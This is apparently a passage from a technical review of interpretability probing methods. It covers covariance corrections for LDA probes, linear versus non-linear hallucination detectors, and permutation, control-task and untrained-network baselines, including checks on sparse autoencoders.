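Even a perfectly estimated probe may not point along the feature it detects. In the toy example, the LDA weights are proportional to (5, −4), although the second coordinate has the same mean for true and false statements and only cancels noise. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives a more extreme example from brain imaging. If one input is the target minus some noise and the other is the noise itself, their sum predicts the target perfectly. Both inputs get the same weight even though only the first is related to the target.

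Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction in 2014 that is now common in neuroscience. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, for example, uses it to find which brain areas contributed to an LDA decoder. The correction replaces the weights w with the pattern

a = Σₓw / (wᵀΣₓw),

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes together. Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score.

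For LDA, the pattern is the difference of means. If a share π of the examples belongs to one class, then Σₓ = C + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, and multiplying this by w = C⁻¹δ gives

Σₓw = (1 + π(1 − π)δᵀC⁻¹δ)δ.

In the toy example, multiplying the within-class covariance by (5, −4) gives (9, 0), which points along δ.

The correction does not remove sampling error. If S is invertible and the correction uses sample estimates, the same algebra gives the difference between the sample means, including all its noise. In the flat-noise case with 200 examples, the pattern would still have a cosine of only 0.22 with δ.

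If a model responds to changes along δ, steering it by adding the probe's weights to an activation should work less well than adding δ, because much of the weight vector only cancels noise. The mass-mean probe of Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark treats the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements as the truth direction, and uses the inverse covariance only to classify statements.

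Sadeghi and Becker tested this by steering with every probe in their family, at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For both concepts in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. For truthfulness, steering with the probe whose λ equaled the average within-class variance had 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means. They could predict which probe in the family would steer best by assuming that only a direction's component along the difference of means has any effect.

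The results for sentiment were less clear. Some directions between the two ends steered 27 to 56% better than the difference of means. When the probe and the steering experiment used the same texts, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The difference of means is therefore a better default for steering than a probe's weights, but it isn't always the best direction.

### Do non-linear probes only make up for poor covariance estimates?

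Lee and colleagues argue that much of the apparent advantage of complicated hallucination detectors over linear probes comes from poor covariance estimates in the probes. They used existing datasets in which the same question or conversation has both a factual and a false answer, and recorded the activation at the last token. The AUROC of a small neural network was always within 0.002 of that of logistic regression, which is good evidence that a linear probe is sufficient for these data.

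Shrinkage LDA closes 73% of the gap between the difference of means and logistic regression. Both of these methods are linear, so the gap is not between linear and nonlinear methods. The 73% figure doesn't measure estimation error either, because LDA would beat the difference of means even with a perfectly known covariance if the mean difference overlapped with high-variance directions. Comparing LDA with and without shrinkage, or with more data, would be a better test of estimation error.

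They also report that removing the mean difference reduces AUROC to 0.499, and conclude that one direction dominates the signal. But this drop would happen with any dataset, because once the training classes have equal means, a linear probe minimises the logistic loss with zero weights. Concept erasure is based on this principle.

Bhandari and colleagues ran the test with more data. They asked models trivia questions, appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer, and trained probes to detect whether the appended word was right. Increasing the number of examples from 20,000 to 1.22 million closed 41% of the gap between LDA and a small neural network on Llama-3.2-3B, and 25% on Qwen2.5-3B.

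| Probe, AUROC on new trivia questions | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| LDA, 20,000 examples | 0.557 | 0.599 |
| LDA, 1.22 million examples | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| The same, with tuned shrinkage | 0.617 | 0.632 |
| Neural network, 1.22 million examples | 0.687 | 0.732 |

Poor covariance estimates therefore explain part of the gap, as Lee and colleagues would predict, but probably not the rest. The Ledoit-Wolf formula gave a shrinkage below 0.0001. That result would not be convincing alone, because the formula treats the examples as independent, even though they come from only 20,000 questions. But Bhandari and colleagues also tuned the shrinkage on separate questions, which avoids this problem, and shrinkage still made little difference. Shrinking the correlations all the way to zero made the probes much worse, so LDA relied on them.

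The remaining gap could exist even if models represent correctness linearly, because the labels record whether the appended word is right, rather than whether the answer is correct. Suppose an activation contains one number that is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and another that is 1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The appended word is right when the two numbers are equal, at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and wrong at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), and no linear probe can separate them. A neural network could separate them perfectly by multiplying the two numbers, even though each is represented linearly.

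Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their neural network may be doing something like this. A simple test would be to keep only the examples ending in "True". The label would then be whether the answer is correct, and any advantage the neural network still had would be evidence of non-linear structure.

Lee and colleagues mainly used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and answers supplied by the datasets, while Bhandari and colleagues used models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and the models' own answers. The two studies' results are compatible because a linear probe can be sufficient for one task and miss useful information in another.

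### Precise but specific to the data

A direction can be estimated precisely on one dataset and still not generalize to others. Lee and colleagues divided the TruthfulQA dataset by question category and found an average cosine of 0.85 between the mean differences of the two parts. If sampling noise caused all of the disagreement, the direction from the whole dataset would have a cosine of about 0.96 with the true direction. But the average cosine between different datasets was only 0.12. At this level of precision, noise would reduce a cosine by less than a tenth, so the directions really differ between datasets.

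Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. Differences in how the datasets were written could also produce different directions, since both parts of TruthfulQA share a format and a style of false answer. In a pilot study, the direction learned from TruthfulQA's supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477, no better than guessing, on 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. More TruthfulQA answers would make the estimate of that direction more precise, but the direction still wouldn't be a general hallucination detector.

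Accuracy on the original task also doesn't reliably predict which probe will transfer. Of the probes Bhandari and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5-3B, the difference of means was the weakest on trivia questions, with a validation AUROC of 0.541. On questions about obscure people and things, it was the best, with an AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.595 for LDA and 0.573 for the neural network. Part of this reversal may come from the labels, because the model often asked which person or thing the question meant, and the scoring counted these replies as wrong.

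## Which probing results survive comparison with random labels and untrained networks?

Probes usually beat the same probes trained on shuffled labels, often by a wide margin. Untrained networks are a harder baseline to beat. For sentiment and parts of speech, probes on networks with random weights do almost as well as probes on trained ones, because the input words already contain much of the answer. The table lists four common baselines and what a researcher can rule out if a probe clearly beats each one.

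| Baseline | What the researcher randomises | What a better score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The match between examples and labels | Sampling noise |
| Control task | The label of each word, wherever it occurs | A probe that only memorises words |
| Random directions | The probe's weights | Very little |
| Untrained network | The model's weights | Structure that the inputs and architecture supply |

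### Shuffled labels

In a permutation test, a researcher shuffles the labels, refits the probe and records its score on held-out examples, then repeats this B times. If the probe with the real labels scores T, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least T) / (B + 1).

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the real labelling as one of the possible shuffles. Without them, someone who tried 20 shuffles and saw none reach T would report a p-value of zero. With them, the smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1), which is 1/1,001 for the 1,000 shuffles in *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a comparison of text and video representations.

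*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies the test to REVE, a model of the brain's electrical activity. A probe distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.860, and none of 100 label shuffles did as well (p = 0.0099). Distinguishing Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia gave 0.670, above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well (p = 0.099) because the shuffled scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.106.

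That study shuffled labels between participants because each participant has one diagnosis. Shuffling in smaller units can make a useless probe look significant. In the earlier example of 100 documents with random labels, a probe trained on half of each document's tokens scored 97% on the other half. If the researcher shuffled the labels token by token, the score would fall to about 50%, and the original 97% would look significant. Shuffling document by document would give 97% again, which would show that the score came from having tokens from the same documents in both the training and test sets.

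For each permutation, the researcher also has to repeat every step that uses the labels. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which decodes how evidence bears on a causal question, reassigned its four labels separately within each scenario and refitted the probe 1,000 times. Where the original analysis had tuned the penalty on the weights, the study tuned it again in every permutation.

Refitting a probe on shuffled labels takes little compute with ridge regression and a fixed penalty, because the predictions are Πy, where y holds the labels and the matrix Π depends only on the activations. *Excess Separability* (2026), a method for detecting whether a model has already seen a benchmark, computes Π once for each layer and fold, so each shuffle then takes only one matrix-vector multiplication for each. With 2,000 examples, 24 layers and 1,000 shuffles, the refitting should take seconds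 on a laptop. Logistic regression doesn't allow this shortcut, so it has to be refitted for each shuffle.

A probe that does better with real labels than with shuffled ones shows that the labels and activations are related, but not why. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to detect correct answers to medical questions. AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.488 with shuffled ones. The paper concludes that the probes detect correctness rather than something spurious, but that doesn't follow. If correct answers tended to be longer, for example, a probe that detected only length would also do better with real labels than with shuffled ones.

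### The best of many layers

The medical study also shows why reporting the best layer's score requires a correction. Probes trained on shuffled labels were at chance on average, but their best layers scored between 0.497 and 0.622 across 16 combinations of model and writing style, with a mean of 0.557. A best-layer score therefore has to exceed the best-layer scores from shuffled labels, not just 0.5. The study's real scores pass this stricter comparison.

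To correct for choosing the best layer, the researcher applies the same shuffle of the labels at every layer, refits all the probes and keeps only the highest score. After B shuffles, the usual formula gives a p-value for the best real layer that needs no further correction. This p-value also accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers.

The Bonferroni correction instead divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 32 layers, each p-value has to be at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, which is impossible with fewer than 639 shuffles. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It counts the k smallest of m p-values as significant if the kth smallest is at most 0.05k/m.

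*Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) shows that this procedure can also run into the limit. Its smallest possible p-value was evidently about 0.008, so with 96 tests, none could be significant unless at least 16 had that p-value. The paper therefore also recomputed the maximum over all tests in every permutation. Another solution is to choose a single score before looking at the data, as *Excess Separability* does.

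### Control tasks

If the activations reveal which word the model is reading, a probe trained on plenty of labelled text can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun, even if the network doesn't represent nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this memorisation by giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random. A word kept its random tag wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed on new sentences only by recognising words and remembering their tags. The paper calls the gap between accuracy on the real and random tags selectivity.

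The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the random one. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech non-linearly. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, lowered the network's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

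This design depends on each word keeping the same random label wherever it appears. If every token had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new text, however much it could memorise, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. Later work often doesn't make this distinction clear. For example, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs.

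*Refit the Probe* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang for a control that shuffles labels between whole sequences. On one task, which tracks whether a count is odd or even, the control probes scored 49.8 to 50.2% and the real ones scored at least 99.97%. The gap is strong evidence against sampling noise, but it doesn't measure how much the probes could memorise.

In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions. A probe that uses attention to combine tokens scored 88.0%, compared with 31.9% for a linear probe. The attention probe scored at chance when trained on random labels, which the paper takes as evidence that the probe wasn't computing the answers itself. But if each question's label was assigned at random, even a probe that could compute the answers would score at chance. Training the same probe on the model's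 input embeddings, or on the activations of an untrained copy, would be a more informative control.

Control tasks have also attracted criticism. They give each word a single label, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb in real English. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task unlike natural language, because the ideal solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored about 94% on the real tags and 74% on the random ones. This made it the least selective probe tested by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. A pretrained model encodes which word it is reading, so it contributes some of that accuracy.

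*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each block, so the cost is

n₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where n₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum covers all later examples. A probe that has to memorise thousands of words makes expensive mistakes along the way, even if its final accuracy is high. The paper reports that this measure, unlike selectivity, doesn't depend on careful tuning of the probe.

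### Random directions and rotations

Some studies compare a probe with random directions in activation space. In the earlier example, two classes have means two standard deviations apart, in flat noise at a width of 4,096. A typical random direction would classify about 50.5% of new examples correctly, while a difference of means estimated from only 200 examples would reach 59%. The comparison mostly shows that fitting a probe works better than not fitting one.

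A fairer comparison gives the random directions the same advantages, for example by drawing thousands and using the training labels to pick the best.

Méloux and colleagues list random rotations of the activations among their possible null models. These can't test an ordinary linear probe, because a probe on the rotated activations can make exactly the same predictions. If R is a rotation, w is the probe's weight vector and x is an activation vector, then (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. A penalty on the length of w doesn't change this, because rotation preserves length.

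### Untrained networks

In 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman reported that recurrent networks with random weights were almost as good as trained ones at predicting parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang recount that the trained networks did clearly better when the probe had less training data. Word identities were easiest to recover from the untrained networks, so a probe with enough labelled text could learn each word's usual tag.

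Hewitt and Liang ran a similar comparison with ELMo. Their untrained network used ELMo's trained word vectors, but the layers that combine words in context had random weights. The last column gives accuracy on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically.

| Representation | Parts of speech | Random tags | Grammatical dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 79.9% |
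| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 89.7% |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 84.5% |

Training raised probe accuracy on parts of speech by less than one percentage point, though the probe on layer 1 still made a quarter fewer errors than the probe on the untrained network. On dependencies, training raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Hewitt and Liang argue that layer 2 does represent parts of speech, even though it barely beats the untrained network, because a probe on layer 2 can't rely as much on recognising words. Their argument is plausible but indirect, since it is based on the second column.

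An untrained network can also beat shuffled labels. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) measured how similarly different image models arrange words shown to them as pictures. Every pair of models agreed more than in any of the shuffles, including pairs with an untrained model. The shuffled baseline therefore shows that the agreement isn't an accident of sampling, but measuring how much of it comes from training requires the untrained model.

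### Dead salmon

The title of Méloux and colleagues' paper refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond. To guard against similar false findings in AI, Méloux and colleagues use the permutation formula with B untrained copies of the network in place of B shuffles. In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, they used 20 copies.

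For sentiment, linear probes were tested with ten-fold cross-validation on BERT's activations, averaged over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than chance, but the difference from untrained networks wasn't significant at any layer. With 20 untrained copies, p is below 0.05 only if the trained network beats them all, so at every layer at least one untrained copy did at least as well as BERT.

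BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the untrained networks grew in the later layers, though it wasn't significant. Each probe also had only 900 training examples in 768 dimensions, so it could miss much of what training added to BERT. Learning curves for probes on both kinds of network would help settle this.

Part-of-speech probes trained on the tokens of 500 sentences were most accurate in the middle layers, as in earlier studies. Only the probes on those layers were more accurate than probes on untrained networks.

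The third experiment used probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. According to the revised version of November 2026, the probe explained 45% of the variance (R² = 0.45) at layer 0, before any transformer block. With randomly initialised blocks, R² fell gradually to 0.38 by the last layer. Trained blocks gave higher scores than random ones, by about 25 standard deviations in the final layers. Chance is an implausible explanation for a gap that large, but the gap in standard deviations doesn't measure how much the model learned about geography. Untrained networks can differ very little from each other, so even a modest gain can be many standard deviations.

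Méloux and colleagues note that the test is valid for any number of copies, and that 20 are enough for a p-value below 0.05. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is low enough only for a single layer chosen in advance. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires 0.0042, so no layer could have passed. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, all 12 layers would have had to outperform all 20 copies for any to pass.

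The revised version uses 100 untrained copies, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.0099. That is still too high for Bonferroni, which requires at least 239 copies, but it is low enough for Benjamini-Hochberg if at least three layers beat every copy. It would take less computation to standardise the scores at each layer and compare BERT's best layer with the best layer of each untrained copy. Twenty copies would then be just enough to test all the layers together.

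They argue more broadly that some questions have several correct answers, so no significance test can choose between them. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that includes only A predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that includes only B. More examples can't distinguish the two explanations, but an intervention can. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation with only B predicts 0.

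### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Comparisons with untrained networks have also cast doubt on a common way of evaluating sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each of 100 features per autoencoder, based on texts that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the feature. The AUROC of these judgements is the feature's interpretability score.

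Three kinds of random model served as baselines for the trained models. One had the weights from before training. Another had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third was the same but kept the trained embeddings. The scores for trained and random models overlapped in Pythia-6.9B, but in the smallest models the random versions scored noticeably lower.

In a further control that helps explain the result, Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. In the other random models, a given token always starts with the same vector, and random weights largely preserve that regularity. If an embedding is x = Dz, where z lists a few active causes and D their directions, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same causes but new directions. Even when the network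 has learned nothing, an autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to a single word, which is easy to describe and scores well.

The features differed in a way that the average score does not show. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models, features at every depth responded to only one or a few.

Two earlier studies found the opposite. In Bricken and colleagues (2023), interpretability scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and in Karvonen and colleagues (2024), autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap between trained and random models was also larger for small models in their own experiments. They add that chess differs from language because a single word is often a useful concept, whereas a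 chess concept such as a knight fork depends on the positions of several pieces. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models, although the paper's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, was easier to read that way.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B. The table compares these partly random autoencoders with fully trained ones.

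| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of a probe on the best single feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The probing result is the most worrying, and picking the best of many features can explain much of it. If the difference between two classes accounts for 1% of the total variance, a typical random direction would classify about 53% of examples correctly. These autoencoders have 73,728 features, and the best of that many random directions would reach about 67%. A high score for the best feature is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has isolated the concept.

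The other two rows show a clear benefit from training. The paper's abstract makes training look less useful, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The baseline that matches full training most closely lets each decoder direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting point stays above 0.8. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction the autoencoder needs to learn, compared with about 0.02 for a random vector at this width. The baseline's good scores are therefore consistent with a lot of learning.

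A simulation by Korznikov and colleagues is stronger evidence that good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the true features. They built activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable. Three other types recovered almost none, although they reconstructed about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but the best recovered only 43% of the features and the rest 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.
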